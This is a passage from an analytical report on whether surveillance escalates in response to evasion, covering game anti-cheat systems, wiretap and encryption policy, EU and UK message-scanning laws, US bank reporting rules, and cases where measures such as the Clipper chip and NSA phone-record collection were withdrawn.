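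Wallhacks are harder to detect from play, because a cheater who knows where an opponent is hiding may look lucky. The server could prevent them by sending each player only the positions of opponents in view, but in a fast shooting game it has to send some positions slightly early, or opponents would appear too late. A research system called BlackMirror keeps hidden positions in a protected part of the player's processor and releases them only when the opponent comes into view. It worked in Quake II, but many home computers lack the necessary hardware.

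Companies can also make their existing detection methods harder to evade by delaying bans. Suppose a cheat has ten components and the anti-cheat software recognises one of them. If bans are immediate, the cheat's developer can test the components one at a time and find the detected one in an afternoon. If each ban takes a week, the same search takes up to ten weeks, unless the developer has ten accounts and perhaps ten computers to test on. FACEIT typically bans flagged accounts within a week of the incident. Other players have to put up with the cheater in the meantime, but the company needs no additional data.

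Some companies have sued cheat sellers instead. Using cheats is not a crime in most countries, although South Korea and China have laws against it, so companies elsewhere have mostly sued for copyright infringement. Blizzard, which makes Overwatch, won $8 million in the United States from a seller called Bossland, which then shut down, but a German court had earlier sided with Bossland. Bungie sued several sellers over its game Destiny 2. Collins and colleagues found that all of them were still in business, but only one still sold a Destiny 2 cheat. Lawsuits can therefore protect a particular game without placing new demands on its players, but they have not ended the trade in cheats.

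Consoles have much less cheating than PCs. Console makers decide what software can run, so a game company has less need to inspect the rest of the machine. Collins and colleagues also think that console players are less competitive, which may explain some of the difference. Console owners reveal little about themselves but have less control over their machines, and Secure Boot and attestation bring part of that tradeoff to the PC.

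Kernel anti-cheat may entirely shut out people who prefer an operating system other than Windows. Because of it, Battlefield, Valorant and Call of Duty do not run on the Steam Machine, a Linux gaming computer that Valve began selling in June 2026. *Anti-cheat je nejlepší zeď, jakou kdy někdo kolem Windows postavil* (Homola, 2026) argues that game studios have in effect built a wall around Windows, to Microsoft's advantage.

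### Moving some of the watching to Windows

Antivirus products have used kernel drivers too. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike took down 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, Microsoft began working on a way for such products to run outside the kernel, as recounted in *Microsoft is moving antivirus providers out of the Windows kernel* (Holwerda, 2025). By late November 2026, eight security companies were preparing to release products that would rely far less on kernel drivers, according to *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026).

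Microsoft's new platform gives these companies the same data they would usually get from the kernel. DbgMan, a pseudonymous researcher, analysed the platform in *WESP* (2026) and found that it includes Microsoft's own kernel driver, which watches programs, files and other activity and can block them. Fewer companies should be able to crash Windows by mistake after the change, but security software can still see just as much of the computer. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft removes antivirus from Windows kernel* reports that Microsoft also wants to tackle anti-cheat drivers, but the products due for release are for security, and kernel drivers remain standard in competitive PC games.

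Riot reduced its monitoring in a different way on 24 June 2026, when it introduced an optional mode in which Vanguard's driver loads when a Riot game starts and stops when the player has finished. According to TweakTown's *Vanguard no longer has to run at startup*, recent versions of Windows keep a record of every driver loaded since the computer started. Vanguard can check that record when the game opens, so it no longer needs to run all day to see what else has loaded.

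To use this mode, a player needs a recent version of Windows 11, Secure Boot, a TPM and three other security features. Tom's Hardware's *Riot Vanguard adds an on demand mode* reports that about 34% of players' machines met these conditions at launch, and that the share was rising by one or two percentage points a month. At that rate, it would be between 40% and 46% by December 2026. Most other players can qualify by changing their settings, but FullCleared's *Riot's Vanguard no longer has to run at all times* reports that about 3% would need new hardware. The mode was still optional in mid-November, and Windows 10 computers still had to load Vanguard at start-up, according to GamerGuru's *League of Legends Vanguard on-demand mode* (2026).

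The option may not stay voluntary for everyone. PC Gamer's *You can finally turn Riot's Vanguard anti-cheat off* reports that Riot may add more checks, and that it plans to keep them optional except for players who reach the highest ranks or the most competitive parts of its games, or who use unusual devices. Cimpanu's news service reports that a new Windows security feature will soon let apps refuse to run on insecure systems, which will make such conditions easier to impose.

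### How well games fit the ratchet thesis

Most of the steps from file checks to Secure Boot were responses to evasion. Riot has an interest in saying so, but cheat developers describe many of the same moves on the forums that Collins and colleagues searched. Still, companies facing similar cheats have made different choices. Valve has kept Counter-Strike 2's own anti-cheat in user mode, and players who want stricter policing can play on FACEIT. The spread of security hardware also mattered. Windows 11 officially requires a TPM, so a game company that demanded one in 2025 would turn away fewer customers than it would have a few years earlier.

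Companies have rarely removed a measure, and they still use file checks and process scans alongside the kernel drivers. Riot's optional mode is the best counterexample, because Riot relaxed an established measure while cheaters were still active. However, the mode only reduces how long the driver runs. The driver still runs in the kernel during play, and players must accept stricter conditions on how their computers are set up to use the mode. WhatsApp made a similar exchange when it moved to encryption.

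Inspecting the player's computer may be approaching its limit, because some cheats no longer run on it. One kind uses an add-on card to copy the game's memory to a second computer. Another, called a pixelbot, analyses the picture on the screen and operates the controls, sometimes from a separate device. Koskinas lists both, alongside kernel cheats, as the favourites in Riot's games over the past five years. Hardware settings can restrict what an add-on card reads, which is one reason Riot's new mode requires them. But a driver on the player's computer cannot find a pixelbot running on a separate device, however much access the driver has. To catch those pixelbots, companies will have to rely more on how people play and what devices they plug in. Riot expects AI to make automated play more sophisticated and easier to obtain.

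## Have states widened surveillance of messages and money in response to evasion?

A player who dislikes anti-cheat software can play another game, but it is hard to live without a phone or a bank account. Governments have long required phone companies and banks to help monitor their customers. Criminals and many people who have done nothing wrong try to escape this monitoring.

### Wiretaps built into the network

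In the early 1990s the FBI told Congress that digital exchanges, mobile phones and call forwarding were making court-approved wiretaps difficult to carry out. Congress responded in 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires phone companies to design their networks so that police with legal authority can listen to a customer's calls and see whom the customer is calling. Congress authorised $500 million to help pay for the changes. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the requirement to broadband providers and many internet phone services.

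Evasion had little to do with CALEA. Criminals used mobile phones for the same reasons as everyone else, and phone companies went digital because it was cheaper and better. Police still needed a court order for each wiretap, so the law did not by itself put more people under surveillance. It did, however, stop companies from building a network that nobody could tap.

The law also does not require a phone company to decrypt its customers' messages unless the company provided the encryption and has the key. The government's main attempt to close this gap, the Clipper chip, had failed by the end of the decade.

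### Encryption without asking for it

Before 2013, people who wanted to encrypt their messages usually had to find and install special software. After Snowden's disclosures, large companies began to do it for them. In 2014 Apple changed the iPhone so that Apple could no longer unlock one for the police. WhatsApp finished encrypting its messages in 2016, and Facebook Messenger began to do so by default in December 2023. Stanley had predicted that people with something to hide would move to channels that were harder to watch. Instead, companies secured the channels people already used, which also made it harder to watch billions of people with little to hide.

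The police argue that they are losing evidence that a court would let them have. The British government points out that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and says the same should apply online. Child abuse cases provide the strongest evidence for this view, because many investigations start with a report from a company that has scanned its users' messages. The American centre that receives these reports got 36.2 million in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the drop came from a new way of grouping reports, but after adjusting for that, the centre still counted only 29.2 million incidents in 2024. Meta, which owns Messenger, accounted for much of the remaining fall.

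The number of cases that fail for lack of evidence is harder to establish. For months the FBI told Congress and the public that encryption had kept it out of nearly 7,800 phones in one year. In 2018 it admitted that it had counted many phones more than once, and the *Washington Post* reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Police have also gained much other evidence from the same phones, such as location records and contact lists, which message encryption does not hide.

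### Why cryptographers object

*Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Abelson, Anderson and other well-known computer security researchers, is the standard statement of the opposing case. Modern messaging apps use a new key for each conversation or message and then delete it, so a thief who steals a phone's keys today cannot read last year's messages. For police to read old messages, someone has to keep the keys, and whoever keeps them for millions of people becomes an obvious target for criminals and foreign spies. Adding a system for police access also makes the software more complicated and so more likely to contain mistakes. A company that gives access to one government will also find it hard to refuse others.

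In 2004 and 2005, intruders at Vodafone's Greek network switched on the wiretapping functions built into its exchanges and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, American officials discovered that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several US phone companies. The hackers stole call records and intercepted the communications of a few people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied information about wiretaps that American courts had ordered, so they may have learned which Chinese agents the FBI was watching. That December, the US cybersecurity agency advised senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted apps.

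The American case is slightly weaker evidence than the Greek one, because the hackers broke into the phone companies' networks broadly, and no public evidence shows that they entered through the wiretap systems. But it does show that, thirty years after CALEA, phone companies could not keep those systems safe.

Two senior officials at GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency, suggested in 2018 that a company could instead add the police to a chat as a silent extra member. This would leave the encryption alone, but the app would have to deceive its users about who was in the conversation. According to Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, the officials expected the details of any such scheme to become public, but did not think criminals would then switch services. If they were right, Stanley's race would slow down, because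 the police could keep using the method after it became public.

### Hacking the device

Police who cannot read a message in transit can try to read it on the sender's phone or computer. This kind of hacking is clearly linked to evasion. In 2015 the FBI took over Playpen, a child abuse site that hid its visitors' locations with the anonymity network Tor. It ran the site for about two weeks and used it to send visitors a program that revealed their real internet addresses. A single warrant covered more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries. Several courts found that the judge had no authority over computers outside the district. A change to the federal rules that was already under way took effect in December 2016. It lets judges approve such searches when the suspect has used technology to conceal a computer's location. Britain also clarified the legal basis for its own hacking powers that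 year.

In 2020 French and Dutch police hacked EncroChat, a company that sold encrypted phones to about 60,000 users, many of them criminals. By June 2023 Europol, the EU's police agency, had counted 6,558 arrests and nearly €900 million seized or frozen as a result. Such hacks are very intrusive but don't affect most people, so some cryptographers prefer them to building a weakness into every phone.

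Police hacking puts everyone else at risk, because it relies on security flaws that nobody has fixed. The GCHQ officials quoted in The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* also said that hacking a target's device conflicts with demands for governments to disclose the flaws they find. Courts have also limited police hacking. In 2025 Germany's constitutional court struck down the use of spyware to read messages in investigations of offences with a maximum sentence of three years or less.

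### The EU's scanning law

Software on a phone can also check messages before encrypting them, a technique called client-side scanning. Apple announced a plan to detect child abuse images this way in 2021 and later shelved it. The technique extends the search from suspects to everyone who has the app, and another paper by many of the *Keys Under Doormats* group described it as, in effect, bulk interception spread across every device.

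The software can recognise known images, which someone has already confirmed as abuse, by comparing them with a database. For new images and for grooming (an adult approaching a child online in order to abuse them), it has to estimate whether the content is abusive. If a service carried a billion images a day and its software wrongly flagged one innocent image in 10,000, it would flag 100,000 innocent images every day, some of them family photographs.

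The EU became involved largely by accident, when a change in telecoms law in December 2020 brought messaging apps under EU confidentiality rules. Some companies were already voluntarily scanning unencrypted messages, and a temporary exemption in 2021 let them continue. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law that would let authorities order companies to scan messages, including encrypted ones.

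The European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026) records that Parliament voted 311 to 228 on 26 March 2026 against renewing the exemption, which expired on 3 April. In July the EU restored it until April 2028. The CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* reports that the new version, at Parliament's insistence, excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. So an established form of monitoring ended while abusers were still active, but returned within four months in a narrower form.

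Talks on the permanent law were due to finish on 8 December 2026. According to a leaked German diplomatic cable from November, reported in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), at least nine countries wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wanted to allow searches only for known images, among specific users and with prior approval. The negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages, but Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that the Irish presidency of the Council then proposed dropping the explicit protection for these messages. The German Bar Association warned that companies might then be able to scan messages on people's phones. On 1 December Breyer (2026), a longstanding campaigner against the law, publicised an open letter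 against indiscriminate scanning from nearly 600 scientists in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*.

In the cable, Spain's representative said that Spanish campaigners had found more than 1,000 child abuse videos on TikTok. This argument has nothing to do with encryption. The people who posted the videos had apparently not needed to hide them very well, so a better search of what companies can already see might have caught them.

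### Britain's notices

Britain has gone further than the EU in one respect, because it can secretly order a company to keep its customers' data readable. In January 2025 the government served such an order, called a technical capability notice, on Apple. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts iCloud backups with keys Apple does not hold. FIPR (2025), a British internet policy group, says the order covered Apple's users worldwide. A court document reported by Computer Weekly, based on assumed facts, suggests the order went beyond this feature to everything stored on iCloud.

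Apple withdrew the feature from Britain in February 2025 instead of building a way in. According to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*, the *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that a second notice covered only British users. Apple launched another challenge in 2026, and on 19 November the tribunal that hears such cases confirmed for the first time that the government had served Apple with a notice. In the first half of 2027, the tribunal will consider whether the notice was lawful.

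The loss has mainly affected ordinary British customers, because most people rely on whatever encryption their phone offers. A careful criminal can still encrypt files with other software before uploading them.

Section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 gives the regulator Ofcom a separate power to order a company to use accredited technology to find child abuse material, even in private messages. Index on Censorship's *Breaking encryption is legally & practically unworkable* (2025) argues that such orders would in effect end encrypted messaging in Britain. Ofcom issued none in 2025 because the government had not yet set the accuracy standards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices*. The standards took effect in September 2026, but by mid-November Ofcom had not announced that any tool had met them.

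Ofcom's new rules for platforms, published that month, do not require client-side scanning. Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that Ofcom said it had no power over devices. For encrypted group chats, its guidance lets platforms judge a group by its picture, description or coded terms supported by a police report. As with WhatsApp's spam controls, the platform uses information other than the content of the messages because it cannot read them.

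The government plans to regulate devices through another law. Under proposals in DCMS's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026), phones would block nude images by default, in the camera and in every app, until users proved they were adults. The announcement describes blocking images but not reporting them, so the plan is less intrusive than scanning for the police. But it would put software that inspects images on every phone and tie adults' phones more closely to their identities. TechSpot's *Signal attacks UK plan to scan devices for nude images* (2026) reported that the Signal messaging app's developers called an earlier version "mass surveillance". To justify the plan, the government mainly cites the growing number of children blackmailed over nude pictures and the many abuse images that children have taken of themselves, rather than evasion.

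### When hiding looks like guilt

People who avoid surveillance may draw more of it. In *Privacy Protests*, Joh (2013) uses the title phrase to mean steps people take to block government surveillance for reasons unrelated to crime, such as buying prepaid phones, paying cash, browsing with Tor or burning their rubbish. Criminals do the same things, and police tend to treat both groups alike. For example, when people in Texas and California bought prepaid phones in bulk, the FBI investigated a possible link to terrorism, and two senators later proposed requiring buyers to show identification. Joh argues that American search law also makes little distinction between the two groups.

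Police have reason to treat a prepaid phone as a clue. Suppose that a city of 100,000 people has 1,000 criminals, and that half of the criminals and 2% of everyone else use prepaid phones. The users would then include 500 criminals and 1,980 innocent people. About one user in five would be a criminal, compared with one person in a hundred in the city as a whole, but the other four out of five would be innocent.

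If a scandal persuades 20% of innocent people to buy prepaid phones, only about one user in 40 is a criminal, so having one is much weaker evidence of crime. When a company encrypts everyone's messages by default, police can infer nothing from a person's use of encryption. Default encryption therefore protects the people Joh describes better than any app they have to seek out. It also removes a way for police to narrow their search, which may be one reason governments turned to proposals that cover every user.

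### Cash reports and split deposits

American financial law went beyond treating evasion as a clue and made it a crime. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 let the Treasury require banks to report large cash transactions, and the Treasury set the threshold at $10,000. Congress was worried about drug money and Americans who hid income in secret foreign accounts, so tax evasion was part of the reason for the law from the start.

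Launderers responded by structuring, which means splitting cash into deposits of less than $10,000 to avoid a report, often with the help of several couriers. In 1986 Congress made both structuring and money laundering crimes. The new penalty for structuring required no new data, although banks then had to look for patterns of smaller deposits to spot the offence.

Structuring, which means splitting up transactions to avoid a reporting requirement, is an offence regardless of where the money came from. Waldemar Ratzlaf brought $100,000 in cash to a Nevada casino to pay part of a $160,000 blackjack debt. When the casino told him it would have to report the payment, he used a limousine and an employee it lent him to visit local banks and buy cheques for just under $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was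 illegal. Later that year, Congress changed the law so that prosecutors no longer had to prove this.

The tax authorities later used the law to seize money from small businesses. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general examined a sample of these cases and found that the money came from a lawful source in about nine out of ten. By then the tax authorities had stopped most seizures of lawful money, and in 2019 Congress wrote similar limits into law. This was a real reversal, since people still structure deposits, but it eased only the punishment, and banks went on reporting as before.

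### Why the reports multiplied

Banks filed about 20.5 million cash reports in the 2024 financial year, many of them because the Treasury has never raised the $10,000 reporting threshold for inflation. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, calculated in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that an adjusted threshold would have been above $70,000 by 2023 and would have cut the number of reports by at least 90%. Inflation has extended a rule meant for very large sums to purchases such as a used car, without any decision to widen it.

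Since 1996 banks have also had to file a suspicious-activity report when a transaction of $5,000 or more looks suspicious, and they may not tell the customer. These reports are more relevant to evasion because they can expose a launderer who stays below the cash-reporting threshold. Banks filed roughly 80,000 in 1997, the first full year. The total was 4.7 million in the 2024 financial year, though by then casinos, money-transfer firms and others had to file them too.

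Fines probably explain much of the increase. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), Előd Takáts pointed out that a government can punish a bank for failing to report a launderer but rarely punishes one for reporting an innocent customer. Suppose a payment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being criminal, a report costs the bank $100, and missing a real launderer would bring a $1 million fine. The expected fine for not reporting is $1,000, so the bank files the report, even though 999 out of 1,000 such reports concern innocent people. Heavier fines lead to more reports on innocent people, which makes the useful reports harder to find. In 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion for failures in its controls, which must have encouraged other banks to report more.

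### Names and owners

In 1998 American regulators proposed requiring banks to identify their customers, find out where their money came from and watch for unusual transactions. The public sent about 250,000 comments, nearly all hostile, and the regulators withdrew the plan in 1999. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Patriot Act required banks to check the identity of anyone opening an account.

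The new identity checks would not have stopped the September 11 hijackers, who had opened American bank accounts in their own names, mostly with their passports. The 9/11 Commission's staff found that the hijackers' transactions had given banks no good reason for suspicion. Officials had wanted identity checks for years, and the attacks made them politically possible.

Evasion explains the next step better. Someone who has to give a name to open an account can set up a company and have it open the account instead. Congress therefore passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, which required about 32 million small companies to tell the Treasury who really owned or controlled them. The rules took effect in January 2024. In March 2025, after lawsuits and complaints about the burden on small businesses, the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, so the rules now cover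 only about 12,000 foreign companies. The EU's highest court had already ended the public's right to search registers of company owners in 2022, though the authorities and banks kept their access.

The American rules are another measure that opponents stopped when it had barely started. In the same month, though, the Treasury sought more data elsewhere, ordering money-transfer and cheque-cashing firms in 30 postcodes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions of more than $200. The EU is also still widening its controls. From July 2027 it will ban anonymous accounts at cryptocurrency companies and cash payments of more than €10,000 to businesses.

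### What the money controls achieve

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In one year they spent $2.4 billion on these controls, reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious-activity reports. The police or another agency contacted the typical bank about roughly 4% of its reports. If that rate held across all 19 banks, only about one alert in 600 led to a further inquiry. The institute wants lighter rules, and the 4% doesn't count times when an agency searched the reports without contacting the bank. But the GAO also found that agencies had looked at only about 5% of cash reports.

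Estimates for the whole industry are much higher. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, put the cost of compliance in the United States and Canada at $61 billion a year in 2024.

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that governments seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. Europol's *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) found that EU countries ultimately confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimated that money-laundering controls take less than 0.1% of criminal income and cost companies more than a hundred times what governments recover. These percentages are rough because nobody knows how much criminals earn. They also leave out crimes that the controls deter and convictions that bank records help to secure. Even so, the estimates would have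 to be far too low for the controls to look like a serious obstacle to organised crime.

### How far evasion explains the two histories

The first claim, that evasion causes escalation, holds for only some of the steps. It fits police hacking, the search for split deposits and the company registers, but not CALEA or the identity checks after 2001. Inflation and fines account for much of the growth in bank reports. The claim partly fits client-side scanning, which governments want because of encryption, but most people who use encryption did not choose it to hide from anybody.

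The histories differ more on the second claim. Governments have lost access to the content of a great many messages since 2013 and have not regained it despite years of trying. Parliament, courts and companies have forced them to narrow or drop several measures. Financial reporting has hardly shrunk. Congress limited the seizures and the Treasury exempted American companies from the ownership register, but cash reports, suspicious-activity reports and identity checks remain. One likely reason is that Apple and WhatsApp can sell privacy to their customers, while a bank that reported less would attract fines and perhaps launderers. American courts have also given bank customers less help. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that people have no constitutional privacy interest in their bank's records, and *Carpenter* left that ruling in place.

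Surveillance has not settled at a stable limit for either money or messages. The $10,000 reporting threshold has not changed in more than fifty years, so inflation makes it cover more transactions every year. For messages, states may stop short of requiring scans on people's own devices. By early December 2026, neither the EU nor Britain had required any company to scan encrypted messages on people's phones, although British law already lets Ofcom order it once a tool is accredited.

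## Why do intrusive measures persist, and when are they withdrawn?

American banks still report cash payments over a threshold that dates from the 1970s, yet the US government no longer collects the whole country's phone records. A good account of why intrusive measures last should explain both facts. In the best-known theory, which comes from the history of government, crises drive the ratchet rather than evasion.

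### Crises and the growth of government

The economist Robert Higgs set out the theory in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a study of how wars and depressions enlarged the US government. In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (2009), he divides each episode into five phases: normal times, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a new normality. The government gives up some powers during retrenchment, but not enough to return to the path it was on before the crisis.

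Higgs's ratchet is a weaker claim than the thesis that escalations are rarely reversed, and it is compatible with a long list of repeals. Suppose an agency runs 100 monitoring programmes, adds 40 in a crisis and later closes 30 of those. It has reversed three-quarters of the expansion but still has ten more programmes than it would have had without the crisis.

In a crisis, frightened people demand that the government do something, usually without knowing what. Officials then turn to plans they already have. Higgs describes the Patriot Act as mostly a collection of provisions the Justice Department had long wanted, and the history of the Act's bank identity checks fits that description. After the crisis, some agencies survive under new names, some laws stay in force, and court rulings become precedents. Above all, people have grown used to a government that does more.

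Crises do not always have this effect. During the depression of 1893–1896, unemployment reached 18%, but President Grover Cleveland refused federal relief because he thought the Constitution left it to local governments and charities. The Independent Institute, which publishes Higgs's book, gives this as evidence that public ideas must also favour expansion. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by Econlib (2014), doubts that crises matter so much. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet it has one of the largest governments in the developed world.

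Higgs's theory does not require evaders, but a later extension brings it closer to an arms race. Hall and Yonk (2025), in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, describe a study of American and Chinese foreign policy in which each country's expansion is a crisis for the other. This leaves less opportunity for retrenchment, so the ratchet is stronger and lasts longer. The same may be true of detectors and evaders. But another study in the same collection has to explain why nuclear arsenals began to shrink in the mid-1960s, more than twenty years before the Cold War ended.

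### Why a measure is hard to drop

Officials usually get more blame for a missed attack than for a needless check. Suppose a screening rule costs travellers $500 million a year in lost time and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of preventing an attack that would do $10 billion of damage. The rule prevents an average of $10 million of damage a year, so dropping it would leave the country $490 million a year better off. But the official who drops it receives none of that saving and would face an inquiry if an attack followed. Banks have a similar incentive to file needless reports to avoid a fine.

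The people who run or supply a measure also gain an interest in keeping it. The Independent Institute notes that a hundred firms received two-thirds of American war business in the Second World War, and that defence contractors became a powerful lobby. Vendors of airport scanners, compliance software and plagiarism checkers have the same interest, though it is harder to show that lobbying has kept any particular check in place.

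People tend to reuse data collected for one purpose for other purposes. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, in *The concept of function creep* (2021), defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in what a data-processing system properly does. One example is the use of athletes' whereabouts records to check their explanations of odd blood results. Each new use adds someone who would object if the collection stopped. An article from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, argues that function creep is the norm for such systems.

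Intrusive measures also persist through inertia, because an emergency power stays in place unless someone acts to end it. Johnson argues in *Permanent Emergency* that emergency powers last mainly because constitutions devote far more attention to how an emergency begins than to how it must end.

### The case against the ratchet

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) that the ratchet theory explains much less than its supporters suppose, because it lacks a mechanism that lets powers rise but stops them from falling. If fear can push a law through a legislature, the legislature should be able to repeal it when the fear fades. The theory also makes odd assumptions about the people who consent to emergency powers, since anyone who expected those powers to be permanent would hesitate to grant them. They attribute the long rise of executive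 power to technology and population instead, and point out that individual rights have grown too. They also doubt that a ratchet, if there is one, must be bad.

Their later book, *Terror in the Balance*, gives more examples. According to "Executive Action", Jay Weiser's review in the Washington Examiner, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War and later struck down limits on communist speech. Within five years of the September 2001 attacks, courts were also rejecting some of the government's detention practices. Weiser takes the book to show that restrictions have never outlasted emergencies.

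That claim goes too far, because Weiser's own review describes how Congress revived several parts of Roosevelt's National Recovery Administration in separate laws after the Supreme Court struck it down in 1935. The Patriot Act is a closer test, because Congress gave 16 of its surveillance provisions an expiry date. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

Blame supplies the mechanism that Posner and Vermeule ask for, because officials are blamed for removing a measure but not for keeping it. But the steel company and the prisoners in their examples knew what had been done to them and could go to court, while people under surveillance often do not know. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not prove that anyone had watched them. Powers used openly against particular people may therefore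 recede as Posner and Vermeule say, while secret monitoring may behave more as Higgs would predict.

Marx asks when public refusal leads officials to abandon a measure and when it leads them to tighten control. Five cases in which measures were withdrawn help answer this question.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a chip that would encrypt phone calls while letting police decrypt them. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could get both halves. To find the right key, police would need a short block of data that the chip sent with each call.

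In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could forge this block. The code that protected it was only 16 bits long, so a computer could expect to find an acceptable forgery after about 65,000 tries, which took less than an hour. A criminal could then use strong encryption designed by the NSA without leaving police any way to read the messages.

In a poll that year, 80% of Americans opposed the chip. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that the US government could tap, and free encryption software was already available. The standard was voluntary, so most buyers ignored it, and by 1996 the chip was defunct. The administration tried other ways of storing keys for police, and in 2000 it lifted most of its limits on exporting strong encryption. Marx adds that legislation increased the penalties for using encryption in a crime, so harsher punishment partly replaced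 police access.

### American phone records

The NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk after September 2001. From 2006 it did so under secret court orders based on section 215 of the Patriot Act. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Analysts could start from a suspect's number and follow its contacts through three steps. If everyone had 40 different contacts, one search could reach more than 65,000 people.

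The public learned of the programme from Snowden in June 2013. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that section 215 did not authorise the programme. The section was due to expire a few weeks later, so Congress had to decide what to do. It passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended bulk collection that November.

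Under the new law, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court's approval to request those within two steps of a particular suspect. The new programme was much narrower, but in 2017 the NSA still received more than 500 million records, including duplicates, from orders that covered 40 targets. The next year it deleted everything it had received since 2015, because companies had sent records that it had no right to hold. It closed the programme in early 2019. The watchdog later found that the programme had cost $100 million over four years and had twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

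Even then, the Trump administration asked Congress to make the legal power permanent. This closely fits Higgs's account, because an agency was holding on to a tool it had stopped using. But Congress let the power lapse in March 2020. This made surveillance less broad, and no equivalent domestic programme is publicly known to have replaced it. Phone companies still keep call records for their own purposes, and investigators can still obtain them with legal authority. By 2019 many people had moved from ordinary calls to apps, which made the records less useful.

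### Apple's plan to scan photos

Apple announced in August 2021 that iPhones would check photos against a database of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Apple's staff would examine an account only after about 30 matches. Apple assumed that the software might wrongly match one innocent photo in a million, so a customer with 100,000 photos could expect 0.1 false matches and had a negligible chance of reaching 30 by accident.

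Critics therefore worried less about accidental mistakes than about function creep, because a government could demand that Apple add political images or other banned material to the database. Within two weeks, researchers had also extracted the matching software from existing iPhones and created unrelated images that it treated as the same, which someone might use to frame an innocent person. A careful abuser could avoid the check by turning off iCloud Photos.

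Apple postponed its scanning plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. The day it confirmed this, it also announced Advanced Data Protection, the optional encryption it later withdrew from Britain. It kept a feature that warns children about nude images but does not report them to Apple. Apple thus moved towards less monitoring, although the scanner it gave up had never been in use.

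No court or legislature forced this decision, but Apple sells phones partly on privacy, and its customers could switch to another brand. In 2024, however, a woman who had been photographed being abused as a child sued Apple for failing to use the tool it had announced.

### Shoes at American airports

In December 2001 Richard Reid tried to set off a bomb in his shoe on a flight from Paris to Miami. In 2006 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began requiring nearly all passengers to remove their shoes at screening. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, ended the rule on 8 July 2025, mainly to shorten queues. Her department said that better technology and other layers of security would keep passengers safe.

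The shoe rule delayed each traveller only briefly, but if two million passengers a day each spent 20 seconds on their shoes, together they lost about 11,000 hours a day. From 2011 travellers could avoid the rule by joining PreCheck, a paid scheme that takes fingerprints and checks their background. Members gave up some privacy about their identity in return for a lighter search. By 2025 many passengers had kept their shoes on at checkpoints for years, which must have made the change easier to defend.

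Some of the newer scanners that should have let passengers keep their shoes on seem to have been inadequate. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the department's inspector general had undercover testers try to smuggle simulated weapons and explosives through checkpoints, then questioned whether the technology was ready for the shoes-on policy. A classified report found that TSA scanners could not screen shoes effectively, according to WTOP's *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its shoes on policy* (2026). Senator Tammy Duckworth called the change an "outrageous" danger. The department disputes the inspector general's claims, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*.

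Duckworth's demand shows that a failed test can bring blame even without an attack. The test found a gap, but it didn't measure how likely a bomber is to use it. So the reduction was real, but it may have been premature.

Passengers are not necessarily monitored less overall. The TSA now uses facial recognition at many checkpoints, and *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data* (Cope and Ladun, 2026) reports that the same inspector general faulted how the agency protects the images. But face scans are an addition rather than a substitute, because they check identity and cannot find a bomb in a shoe, and the TSA was introducing them anyway.

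### Detectors of AI-written text

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, universities began using software that estimates whether a student's essay came from an AI model. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already had, added such a detector in April 2023 and claimed a false positive rate under 1%. Vanderbilt University switched it off four months later. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, so a 1% error rate would have meant about 750 papers wrongly flagged.

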